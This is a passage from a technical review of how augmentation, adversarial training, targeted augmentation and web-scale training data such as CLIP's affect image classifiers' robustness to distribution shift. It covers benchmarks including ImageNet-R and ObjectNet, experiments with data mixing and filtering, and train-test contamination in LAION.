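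The table shows how augmentation changed a ResNet-50's results, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the change on ordinary test images, and the second is the change under shift. For the blurry photographs, the first number is the change on the full ImageNet validation set. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor.

| Training method | ImageNet-R | Blurry photographs | French shopfronts | Clothing |
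|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | −0.2 / +1.8 | −0.3 / +1.8 | −1.3 / −0.7 | +1.3 / +0.7 |
| Stylised images | −1.0 / +5.4 | −1.5 / +2.0 | −2.7 / −2.6 | +2.6 / +2.0 |
| AugMix | +0.8 / +5.0 | +1.4 / +4.3 | +0.6 / +1.3 | +2.8 / +2.2 |
| DeepAugment | +0.4 / +6.1 | +0.6 / +4.5 | −3.3 / −2.4 | +2.1 / +1.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | −0.1 / +10.7 | −0.3 / +7.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Adversarial training | −17.2 / −4.7 | −22.3 / −12.9 | not reported | not reported |

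DeepAugment combined with AugMix is the clearest success. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 46.8% while ID accuracy hardly changed, so better ID accuracy cannot explain the gain. Taori and colleagues added models trained this way to their testbed and measured an effective robustness of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger ResNeXt-101.

Texture bias is a plausible explanation because some abstract renditions lack the natural textures that models rely on, as *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) also points out. AugMix and DeepAugment don't imitate artworks, yet they help about as much as training on stylised images. This suggests that stylised images don't help only because they resemble the paintings in ImageNet-R.

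The results on blurry photographs support a more direct link between synthetic and natural shift. Models ranked in a similar order on real and simulated blur, and the combined method was best on both. With only 1,000 photographs, each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the gains from speckle noise and stylised images could be due to chance, but the combined method's 7-point gain is much less likely to be.

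Augmentation did little to improve accuracy on the French shopfronts. A standard ResNet-50 classified 72.8% of the in-distribution (ID) test images correctly but only 43.3% of the French ones. AugMix raised accuracy on the French images by 1.3 points. A baseline with a slope of 1 on the logit scale would predict about 0.8 points of that gain from the higher ID accuracy, and the remaining half point is no larger than sampling error. The other three methods lowered accuracy on the French images. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the French buildings differ noticeably in architecture and shop design. Distorting the texture of North American shopfronts would not teach a network to recognise those differences.

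We can learn little about augmentation from the other shopfront shifts because they barely hurt the ordinary network. It lost 1.4 points with the older camera and about a point or less in the earlier years.

On clothing, every augmentation in the table improved the score under shift, but improved the ordinary score more. Random erasure, which deletes rectangles from the training images to imitate hidden parts of a garment, improved both scores by 1.3 points. It raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6, while stylised images, which were not designed to imitate hidden parts, raised it to 43.2. Roughly imitating a shift is evidently not enough to make a network robust to it.

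### Can adversarial training help with renditions?

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R. Another adversarially trained model, from the testbed of Taori and colleagues, gained 5.7 points of relative robustness on the same dataset, with an effective robustness of 22.7. But its architecture also included denoising blocks, which smooth the network's internal features, so the gain can't be credited to adversarial training alone.

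Another model, an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, reached 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the highest accuracy of any model in the testbed trained without extra data. Its effective robustness was 7.5 points. AdvProp uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary accuracy as well, and EfficientNets have high ID accuracy to begin with.

Some forms of adversarial training can help with renditions, but the plain version may lose more accuracy than it gains. Separating the effects would require training the same architecture with and without adversarial examples. Taori and colleagues suggest such an experiment, using AdvProp on the kind of ResNeXt that DeepAugment was tested with.

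### How the two studies fit together

The two studies' measurements largely agree. Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, but a large amount on ImageNet-R and some on the anchor frames of both video sets. Hendrycks and colleagues found large gains on ImageNet-R and blurry photographs, and little or nothing on clothes and French shopfronts. They also report that varied augmentation does not usually help much on ImageNet-A.

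The two papers disagree mostly about how broad a conclusion to draw. Hendrycks and colleagues criticized a 2019 draft of the other paper that covered only ImageNetV2 and one of the video sets. Their results refute the claim that synthetic augmentation never helps with natural shift, but not the later, weaker claim that it fails to help consistently, which is close to their own conclusion.

Augmentation helps when the shift affects texture or local image statistics (patterns among neighbouring pixels, such as blur and noise). It does little when the shift changes the objects themselves, their surroundings or the angle of view. Even on ImageNet-R, the relationship between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness differs greatly between methods. The correlation is 0.35 overall, but 0.76 when adversarially trained models and those with extra data are left out.

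This explanation is more useful than the distinction between synthetic and natural shift, but it is incomplete. Nobody has an independent measure of how much of each shift is texture, so researchers may call a shift textural only because augmentation helped. The ranking on real and simulated blur is better evidence because the link between the two was clear in advance.

### Augmentation designed for a known shift

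If general augmentation doesn't alter the features that shift, a researcher who knows which features those are can alter them directly. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) studies how to do this when the data come from several "domains", such as individual cameras or hospitals.

Some background details in a camera-trap photograph, such as the exact position of two trees, are useless for identifying an animal in a new place. Others help because they show the habitat, such as savanna or rainforest. Flipping the image leaves the misleading details in place, while replacing the background at random also removes the evidence of habitat. A targeted augmentation changes the useless details but preserves that evidence.

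Gao and colleagues analysed the three options in a linear regression model with unlimited images from each training domain. Suppose that there are $n$ training domains and $p$ features that vary between domains, of which $q$ are useful. Let $K$ be the extra squared error of a model that ignores all $p$ features, compared with the best possible model. The expected extra error on new domains is then

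- at least $K(1-n/p)$ without augmentation or with generic augmentation, if $n$ is smaller than $p$
- exactly $K$ if the augmentation randomises all $p$ features
- at most the following with targeted augmentation:

$$K\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{2(q+2)\ln(4nq)}{n(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

Here $\gamma^2$ measures how much domains differ from each other relative to the variation within each one, and must be greater than 1. The number $r$ can be any value between 0 and 1 for which $n > 2(q+2)\ln(4nq)/(1-r)^2$.

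The paper's simulations use 5 useful features, 500 useless ones and $\gamma^2 = 10$. With these values, 250 training domains and $r = 0.3$, the extra error is at least 50% of $K$ without augmentation, but at most 3.4% of $K$ with targeted augmentation. This is because 250 domains are too few to learn which of the 505 features matter, but enough to learn how to use 5. More photographs from the same cameras would not help, because they would not add domains.

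Generic augmentation helps in the simulations when there are few images, because it prevents the model from memorising individual examples. Gao and colleagues assume that the new domains come from the same population as the training domains, so their result doesn't cover a shift to a kind of place unlike any in the training data.

They tested the idea on three real datasets:

- For iWildCam, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had photographed the same species.
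- For Camelyon17, they randomly varied the colours of the tissue stains, which differ between hospitals.
- For BirdCalls, a set of recordings from different microphones, they pasted each bird call into another recording from the same region and varied the settings that imitate microphone gain.

The table lists the ID score, then the score on new cameras, hospitals or microphones. The scores are accuracy for Camelyon17 and macro F1 for the other two datasets. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, which penalise both missed and false identifications.

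| Dataset | No augmentation | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 46.5 / 30.2 | 48.9 / 33.3 | 50.2 / 36.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 89.3 / 65.2 | 94.9 / 75.3 | 96.7 / 90.5 |
| BirdCalls | 70.0 / 27.8 | 71.2 / 31.8 | 75.6 / 37.8 |

On iWildCam, the targeted method lies above the baseline trend line that Miller and colleagues fitted, while generic augmentations move models along it. BirdCalls has no such line, but a method that filters out background noise has almost the same in-distribution score as the targeted method (75.4) and scores 6.2 points lower on new microphones.

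Camelyon17 also lacks a useful trend line, but the gain of 25.3 points from stain variation, averaged over 20 training runs, is strong evidence of relative robustness at the test hospital. It is less certain that stain variation would help as much at other hospitals, since all the test slides come from that one.

Most of the gain on these two datasets came from varying the background at all, and preserving the habitat added a smaller gain. When Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from any training camera, the score on new cameras rose 4.5 points to 34.7, compared with a 6.3-point rise for the targeted version. Pasting bird calls into recordings from any region raised the score 5.9 points to 33.7, compared with 10 points for the targeted version.

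Targeted augmentation also improved a large CLIP model fine-tuned on the same data, though by less. The score rose from 43.5 to 45.5 on new iWildCam cameras. At the new Camelyon17 hospital, accuracy rose from 96.0% to 97.1%, which cut errors by more than a quarter.

These methods need more knowledge than general augmentation. Someone has to identify what differs between domains, decide which differences are useful, and find a way to change the rest. For iWildCam, this also required an outline of each animal. The gains are large partly because each method is specific to its problem, so there is no reason to expect that varying stain colours would help with camera traps.

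### Generated training images

An image generator could in principle supply the missing variation without a hand-written procedure, by producing labelled pictures of an object in any setting or style. But generated pictures may also differ from photographs in other ways.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on images generated by Stable Diffusion. These images differ enough from ImageNet's photographs to lower classifiers' accuracy significantly, even without a deliberate shift. To reduce this difference, *CNS-Bench* uses ImageNet's own images to learn a new "word" for each class, which it includes in the generator's prompt.

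The benchmark uses generated images for testing, so its results are only indirect evidence about training. But a network trained on generated images would face a distribution shift when applied to real photographs. Fitting the generator more closely to ImageNet might reduce that shift, but it could also bring back ImageNet's usual backgrounds and viewpoints, which are among the things the generated images would need to vary.

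## Larger and more diverse training data

Researchers can collect more real training images instead of altering existing ones or generating new ones. A bigger dataset may be a larger sample from the same distribution $D$, or it may include images from other sources, which changes $D$. Most very large datasets differ from ImageNet in both ways, so if a model trained on a billion web images is unusually robust, we can't tell from that alone whether the number of images or their origin is responsible.

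### Extra data in the ImageNet testbed

The table gives the effective robustness on ImageNetV2 of the extra-data models that Taori and colleagues single out, all more accurate than a ResNet-50.

| Model | Training data | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt (several) | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | ImageNet and 300 million JFT images | 1.1 |
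| ResNet-101 | 300 million JFT images | −0.23 |

These gains are small, because ordinary models range from about −0.9 to +1.0 on the same test set. They also don't consistently increase with dataset size. The ResNet-152 has the highest value, although its classes come from the full ImageNet collection, which has only about 14 million images. The ResNet-101 was trained on about 300 times as many images as a standard ImageNet model and gained nothing. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels might explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

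Other shifts leave more room for improvement. A model trained on extra data has the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R, at 29.1 points. NoisyStudent's effective robustness is 2.4 points on the frame sequences in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 points on those in YTBB-Robust. Extra data was the only intervention in the testbed that helped on several kinds of natural shift, but it did not help every model, and most of the accuracy drop remained even with a thousand times more data.

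### More images of the same kind

To isolate the effect of dataset size, Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, ranging from half of the training set to 1/32 of it (about 40,000 images). Models trained on fewer images were less accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but they stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies, so their effective robustness did not change.

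In a second experiment, the team trained models on 500, 250 or 125 classes and tested them all on the 125 classes they had in common. As before, accuracy changed but effective robustness did not. Miller and colleagues found the same in experiments with small subsets of CIFAR-10.

All of these subsets are smaller than the original datasets. Taori and colleagues point out that extra data might improve robustness only once ID accuracy is nearly saturated, which experiments of this size would not show.

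Results from later CLIP models make such a threshold less likely. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* compared the overall accuracy of 84 CLIP models with their accuracy on ImageNet images that have a particular feature, such as an unusual shape or a small object. Some of these models were trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, the public web collection, and models trained on all three sizes followed the same trend. These comparisons use subsets of the ImageNet validation images, so they are less direct than a test on newly collected photographs, but they cover the range of sizes that the ImageNet experiments could not.

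### CLIP's results on natural shifts

CLIP showed much larger gains than any model in the testbed. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and reported that zero-shot models shrink the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

The easiest comparison is between CLIP and a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy. The figures below are from *CLIP*, OpenAI's web page announcing the model.

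| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Because the two models have the same ID accuracy, any baseline line predicts the same accuracy under shift for both. The last column is therefore exactly the difference in effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, which use all 1,000 classes. It is only an approximation on the other sets, which use fewer classes, because the relevant ID accuracy there is the accuracy on the shared classes. Having fewer classes also explains how CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet.

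The ResNet-101 loses 11.9 points on ImageNetV2 and CLIP loses 6.1, so CLIP avoids about half of the drop, compared with about an eighth for NoisyStudent. The difference on ImageNet-A is the largest in the table but the least informative, because of how that set was filtered.

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), all the CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts. However, their relative robustness did not improve on ImageNetV2, where the corresponding ImageNet classifiers benefit from much higher in-distribution accuracy. On the benchmark's tests other than natural shifts, CLIP generally did not beat standard models, so training on 400 million image-text pairs did not protect it against image changes in general.

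All of these comparisons use ImageNet as the only ID test set, which favours CLIP for the reasons Shi and colleagues gave. The differences in accuracy on sketches and household objects are still real, and researchers wanted to know what caused them.

### Five possible causes

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in so many ways that comparing the two cannot identify the cause. Fang and colleagues considered five candidates:

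- the size of the training set
- the training distribution, meaning where the images come from and how they were chosen
- text instead of class labels during training
- text at test time, in the written prompts that describe each class
- the contrastive loss, which is the name for CLIP's training objective

The study left out architecture and model size because Radford and colleagues had already found that neither affected the robustness of CLIP models. It ruled out training-set size by citing the subsampling experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, without running a new experiment. The LAION results supply the missing evidence for larger datasets.

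To test the effect of text, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and real captions. ImageNet's standard release has no captions, but many of its images come from Flickr, and an older release lists each image's web address. The researchers took the Flickr images that were also in the 2012 training set and retrieved their original titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, and the text for 94% of them contains the name of their ImageNet class.

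They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on these images and captions, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on the same images with class labels. On most natural shifts, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

Half a million captions may be too few for a model to learn much about language. The team therefore gave the model OpenAI's text encoder, which had learned from the full 400 million pairs, and trained only the image encoder from scratch. In another version, they also continued training the text encoder. Both versions were more accurate than a model trained only on ImageNet-Captions, but their effective robustness was no higher.

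These models are weak, which limits what we can conclude from the experiment. The best one trained entirely on ImageNet-Captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, which is so low that a moderate benefit on sketches would be hard to see. Another experiment used all of ImageNet, with captions such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. That model reached 76.6% on ImageNet and behaved like an ordinary classifier under shift. But its captions contained no more information than the labels, so the experiments tested real captions only at low accuracy.

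### Removing the text from web data

In the ImageNet-Captions experiment, Fang and colleagues added text to ImageNet's images. They also did the reverse, removing nearly all the text from data that make CLIP robust.

1. They started with YFCC-15M, which has about 14.8 million captioned Flickr images.
2. They took a vision transformer pre-trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of the same picture.
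3. They searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and kept an image if exactly one class matched. This gave YFCC-Classification, with 1.69 million labelled images in 953 classes.
4. They fine-tuned the network on these labels as an ordinary classifier, without a language model.

The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model with the same architecture, trained on all the images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, even though the classifier used text only to look up class names for about a ninth of the images.

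This is stronger evidence against language as the source of the robustness than the first experiment, because it starts with a robust model and shows that the robustness remains without the captions. It also addresses the possibility that text helps only when combined with web data.

The two remaining causes were easier to test. In more than a hundred experiments with a trained CLIP model, the team varied the prompts, class names and number of synonyms, and put random words around the names. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing the model's predictions with random guesses had the same effect, which is the statistical artefact described earlier for Miller and colleagues' models.

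Tests of the contrastive loss used models pre-trained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which learn from images without labels. These models had little or no effective robustness. But the YFCC classifier also began with contrastive pre-training, so the experiments don't rule out that a contrastive loss improves robustness only when the training images are more varied. A classifier trained from scratch on YFCC-Classification would have settled this, but it was too inaccurate for a useful comparison. The 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R in the older testbed suggest that varied data can help ordinary classifiers a great deal, at least with renditions.

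The remaining explanation for the robustness is the training distribution, and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this with larger models. For every architecture in that study, zero-shot CLIP models trained on any of six web datasets were the most robust to shifts from ImageNet. Neither CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions nor ordinary ImageNet classifiers were robust.

### Does diversity explain the difference?

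Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse training distribution". Their experiments show that the training distribution matters, but don't measure its diversity. ImageNet-Captions and YFCC-15M both consist of Flickr photographs, so a wider choice of websites cannot explain the difference in robustness between models trained on them. The datasets differ mainly in how the images were selected. ImageNet's makers searched for particular objects and had people check that each picture clearly showed one, whereas YFCC-15M includes whatever people uploaded with an English title or description.

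This selection may have removed unusual views, cluttered scenes and odd examples of each class. Varying the diversity within classes while keeping the number of images fixed would test this.

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built several training sets from LAIONet, a set of LAION images whose captions match ImageNet classes. A CLIP text encoder scores how well each caption fits its class, and images that score below a threshold are left out. Lowering the threshold makes the images more varied. Each training set used a different threshold but had about 450,000 images, the same number as ImageNet-Captions.

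Wen and colleagues found that models trained with lower thresholds were more robust, meaning that their accuracy on each class depended less on the number of training images in that class. A model that is robust in this sense also does well on rare classes. They did not measure accuracy on ObjectNet or sketches in this experiment, so it supports the idea that variety within a class is useful but does not show that variety produces robustness to natural shift. They also found that a model needs more data to reach the same accuracy when the data is more varied.

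Results from Wen and colleagues help explain how CLIP can learn from web data, in which some classes are far more common than others. In YFCC-Classification, the most common class has 280,351 images and the rarest has one. An ordinary classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes at every training step and becomes biased towards the common ones. CLIP only has to distinguish the captions in the current batch, and a batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions covers about 600 classes. When Wen and colleagues made an ordinary classifier choose from a random subset of classes at each step, its bias fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. More descriptive captions reduced CLIP's bias further.

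Text and the contrastive loss may therefore improve robustness indirectly, because they let a model learn from varied, unlabelled and badly balanced images, even if they add nothing when the training images are the same. Fang and colleagues similarly note that captions remove the need for consistent class labels.

### Different sources help with different shifts

If diversity were enough, combining images from many places should produce the most robust model. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested this with six sources of image-text pairs:

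- YFCC, with 15 million pairs from Flickr
- LAION, with 15 million pairs from web pages
- Conceptual Captions, with 12 million pairs from web pages
- RedCaps, with 12 million pairs from selected forums on Reddit
- Shutterstock, with 15 million pairs from the stock-photo site
- WIT, with 5 million pairs from Wikipedia

One study trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each of six sources of image-text pairs. It varied the training length and number of pairs, so that each source produced its own line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy under shift. On ImageNetV2, all six lines nearly coincided. On the other shifts they separated, and no source was best on all of them. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead on ImageNet-R. Wikipedia's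 carefully curated images did not necessarily produce more robust models than barely filtered web data.

In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, models trained on LAION coped better with unusual shapes than models trained on OpenAI's data, but worse with unusual backgrounds and poses. Compared with ImageNet models, CLIP models were more robust on six of ten visual factors, including colour, texture and object size, but less robust to unusual poses and partly visible objects. The pose result is surprising because CLIP made a large gain on ObjectNet, which varies the rotation of objects. It suggests that a high ObjectNet score need not mean better recognition of unusual poses.

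### Why mixing sources can dilute robustness

Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION, keeping the total at 15 million. The resulting line lay between the lines for the separate sources, and it moved smoothly from one to the other as they changed the ratio. When they used all 30 million pairs, the line still lay between the two, so the mixture was less robust than the better source alone.

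Averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model with equal weights gave nearly the same relationship between accuracy on the standard test set and accuracy under shift as training one model on an equal mixture of the two datasets. The method also worked with all six sources, so someone considering a new source can estimate its effect on robustness without retraining on the combined data.

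The paper offers a simple mathematical explanation, using a two-class model much like the Gaussian one behind the baseline line. Here each dataset has its own direction separating the classes: $\theta$ for the training source, $\theta_1$ for the ID test set and $\theta_2$ for the shifted one. With many input dimensions and a correspondingly large training set, a linear classifier's accuracy on test set $j$ approaches

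$$\mathrm{acc}_j = \Phi\big(k\,s_j\cos(\theta_j,\theta)\big)$$

Here $s_j$ measures how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in that test set. The number $k$ depends on the training data's own noise, the number of training examples and the training algorithm. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both accuracies and dividing gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{s_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{s_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

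Because the factor $k$ cancels, more data from the same source raises $k$ and both accuracies but does not move the line. A different source changes $\theta$ and therefore the slope. This reproduces the subsampling results and the separate lines for the six sources.

When two sources are combined, the new $\theta$ is a weighted average of theirs, and the slope lies between the two original slopes. In an invented example, all directions lie in one plane, $s_1 = s_2$, the ID direction is at 0 degrees and the shifted direction is at 60. Source A, at 10 degrees, gives a slope of 0.65; source B, at 25 degrees, gives 0.90; and an equal mixture, at 17.5 degrees, gives 0.77. A model with 80% ID accuracy then has an accuracy under shift of 70.9% with source A, 77.7% with source B and 74.2% with the mixture.

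Dilution in this sense is measured between models with equal ID accuracy. If adding source A to source B also increases the total amount of data, ID accuracy may rise. If it rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the mixed model gets about 79% right under shift, slightly more than the model trained on source B alone. The mixed model is then the better one to use, despite its lower effective robustness. Nguyen and colleagues are right that adding sources indiscriminately wastes some of the robustness of the best one, but accuracy under shift doesn't necessarily fall as a result.

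Their models are also small by current standards, trained on at most 15 million pairs in most experiments. They argue that the lines should hold for larger models because earlier work found reliable trends across model sizes and amounts of data, but they did not train large models to test this.

### Choosing data with a model

LAION's creators used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to compare each web image with its text and discarded pairs whose similarity was below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their Gaussian model, this kind of filtering can make training data more robust if the filter is more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered data. Favouring examples consistent with the filter's predictions then moves the trained model's slope towards the filter's, but not past it. They note that nobody had yet shown that CLIP meets this condition for the LAION data.

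*DataComp* (2023) is a benchmark for choosing training data, in which researchers apply different filters to a common pool of image-text pairs from the web and train CLIP models on the results. Models trained with different filters followed the same reliable trend between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on its distribution shifts, and this trend was above the one for ImageNet-trained models. Changing the filter therefore mostly moved models along the web-data trend rather than to a new one.

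Moving along the line can still greatly improve accuracy under shift. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) describes a network trained to select image-text pairs. On DataComp's medium scale, a model trained on the pairs it selected scored 37.1% on ImageNet and averaged 29.8% under ImageNet's shifts, while a model trained on DataComp's own selection scored 29.7% and 23.9%. A straight line on the logit scale through DataComp's medium and large results predicts about 29.4% under shift for a model with 37.1% on ImageNet. The better selection raised accuracy under shift by almost 6 points, and nearly all of that gain is expected from the higher ImageNet accuracy.

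The same paper tested two ways of using the ImageNet training images. Adding them directly to the web data greatly improved accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but not on ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R. Using them instead to fine-tune the selection network improved accuracy on ImageNet and all of its shifts. The web images that this network chose were relevant to ImageNet's classes but came from a much wider range of settings and styles than ImageNet's own images.

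Images relevant to the task raise in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and the variation among them determines how much of that accuracy remains under a given shift. This explanation fits the rest of the evidence better than the simpler view that more data or more diverse data is better.

### Newer encoders and multimodal chat models

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models, including CLIP and SigLIP2, a more recent image-text encoder trained with a different loss and on different data. SigLIP2 did best in nearly all their classification tests. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP, while people get about 90% of those images right.

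ImageNet-A is the only one of the classification test sets that is an established natural shift. The others add misleading written labels to the scene or use generated images. Jia and colleagues suggest that SigLIP2's more diverse or better-targeted data may explain its lead, but they did not separate the effect of the data from that of the loss or model size. A better encoder would probably also gain a lot on ImageNet-A from higher ImageNet accuracy alone.

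Multimodal chat models combine an image encoder with a language model. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* reports that versions of one, LLaVA, beat CLIP on difficult images from ImageNet-D, even though LLaVA uses a frozen CLIP or SigLIP encoder. The language model evidently helps LLaVA make better use of the encoder's output. But ImageNet-D consists of generated images, and the models had to choose among only four classes.

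Models that do well on ordinary images can still fail badly on altered ones. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open chat models on synthetically altered images. Qwen3-VL-30B answered 90.7% of the questions correctly on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, but lost 29.4 points under the worst alteration. Artificially enlarging an image or warping it slightly often did more harm than adding heavy noise. These results provide little evidence about natural shifts, because robustness to synthetic changes was only weakly related to robustness to natural shifts in earlier models.

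Volkov and colleagues' relabelled ImageNet images provide more direct evidence. GPT-5.4 lost far less accuracy on stylised depictions than EfficientNetV2 did. But the shift is mild, and calculating effective robustness from this result would require baseline models of similar accuracy and training data.

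## Whether web-scale training generalises or has already seen the test domain

Many people take CLIP's high accuracy on sketches and paintings as evidence that web training teaches a model to recognise objects in unfamiliar kinds of image. This argument assumes that sketches and paintings lie outside CLIP's training distribution. If they do, CLIP generalises to new domains, and we could expect it to cope with others it has never seen.

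CLIP performs well on sketches, but they may not be out-of-distribution for it. Researchers called them out-of-distribution when they were training classifiers on ImageNet, whereas CLIP was trained on images from the web, where drawings are common.

### Duplicated images and contaminated domains

Training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. Sample contamination means that the training data contain a test image or a near copy of it. Domain contamination means that they contain other images in a style or domain that is supposed to be new to the model, such as a pencil sketch of a cat when the test image is a pencil sketch of a teapot. Deleting duplicates removes sample contamination but leaves most domain contamination.

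*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) drew this distinction to challenge an earlier result from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). All five people who wrote the earlier paper also worked on the later one.

### Removing the images closest to the tests

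Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues first searched training sets for near copies of the images in ImageNet-Sketch. LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, contains near copies of 3.1% of them, while ImageNet's own training set contains near copies of 0.04%.

Duplicates are too rare to explain CLIP's results, but looser similarity might. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when LAION had nothing similar, and up to 69% when LAION had a near copy. This correlation could mislead, because a common object drawn in an ordinary way is probably both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. The team therefore removed similar images and retrained the model:

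1. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing the numerical representations that an existing CLIP model gives them.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar image in the ImageNet training set.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one.
4. They trained a new CLIP model on what was left.

The training data started as LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION, plus the ImageNet training set. After deletion, no remaining LAION image was closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet training image was. The table shows zero-shot accuracy after different rounds of deletion.

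| Training data | Images deleted | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

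An ordinary ImageNet classifier with 68.3% ID accuracy would get roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model whose training data was pruned against that set got 44.8%, so its effective robustness was about 31 points, compared with about 36 before pruning. Using ImageNet as the only ID test set overstates the effective robustness of web-trained models, but it hardly affects the size of this drop. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that training images highly similar to the test images are one reason for CLIP's performance, but not the main one.

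They were careful not to claim that they had tested CLIP on an unseen domain. Their method deletes training images that are close to particular test sketches, but keeps sketches of other subjects or in other styles. Removing a whole domain would require a classifier for it, and they doubted that anyone could draw the boundary fairly. They were unsure, for example, whether a tattoo counts as a sketch, or whether a photograph of an object with a small sketch on it does.

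### Sorting LAION into photographs and renditions

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built a classifier to separate natural images from renditions. One person labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Natural images keep fine texture, and they include realistic computer graphics and lightly filtered photographs. Renditions have flat or simplified texture, as most sketches, paintings and graphics do. The ambiguous class includes collages, images that are mainly text, and other borderline cases. Two more people relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

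The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these images. For each domain they set a strict threshold, at which 98% of the validation images that a classifier accepted really belonged to the domain. They then kept the classifier that found the most images at that threshold. Even the best ones found only 41% of the natural validation images and 35% of the renditions. Applied to LAION-200M, they produced two datasets:

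- LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images
- LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million images

Nearly two thirds of LAION-200M went into neither.

The team also used the classifiers to check the earlier pruning. At the strict threshold, renditions make up 7.9% of LAION-200M but only 0.4% of ImageNet. In the LAION data pruned against all six test sets, they still make up 6.4%, or about 12 million images. The pruning had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions, so its result provides little evidence about how a model that has never seen a drawing would perform.

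The test sets also mixed natural images with renditions. Among 1,000 hand-labelled images from each set, the team found 22 natural images in ImageNet-R, 49 in ImageNet-Sketch and 101 in the painting portion of DomainNet. DomainNet's photographs included 111 renditions. The team therefore made clean versions with the same strict classifiers, which kept 15,847 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R and 34,564 of the 50,889 in ImageNet-Sketch.

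### Training without renditions

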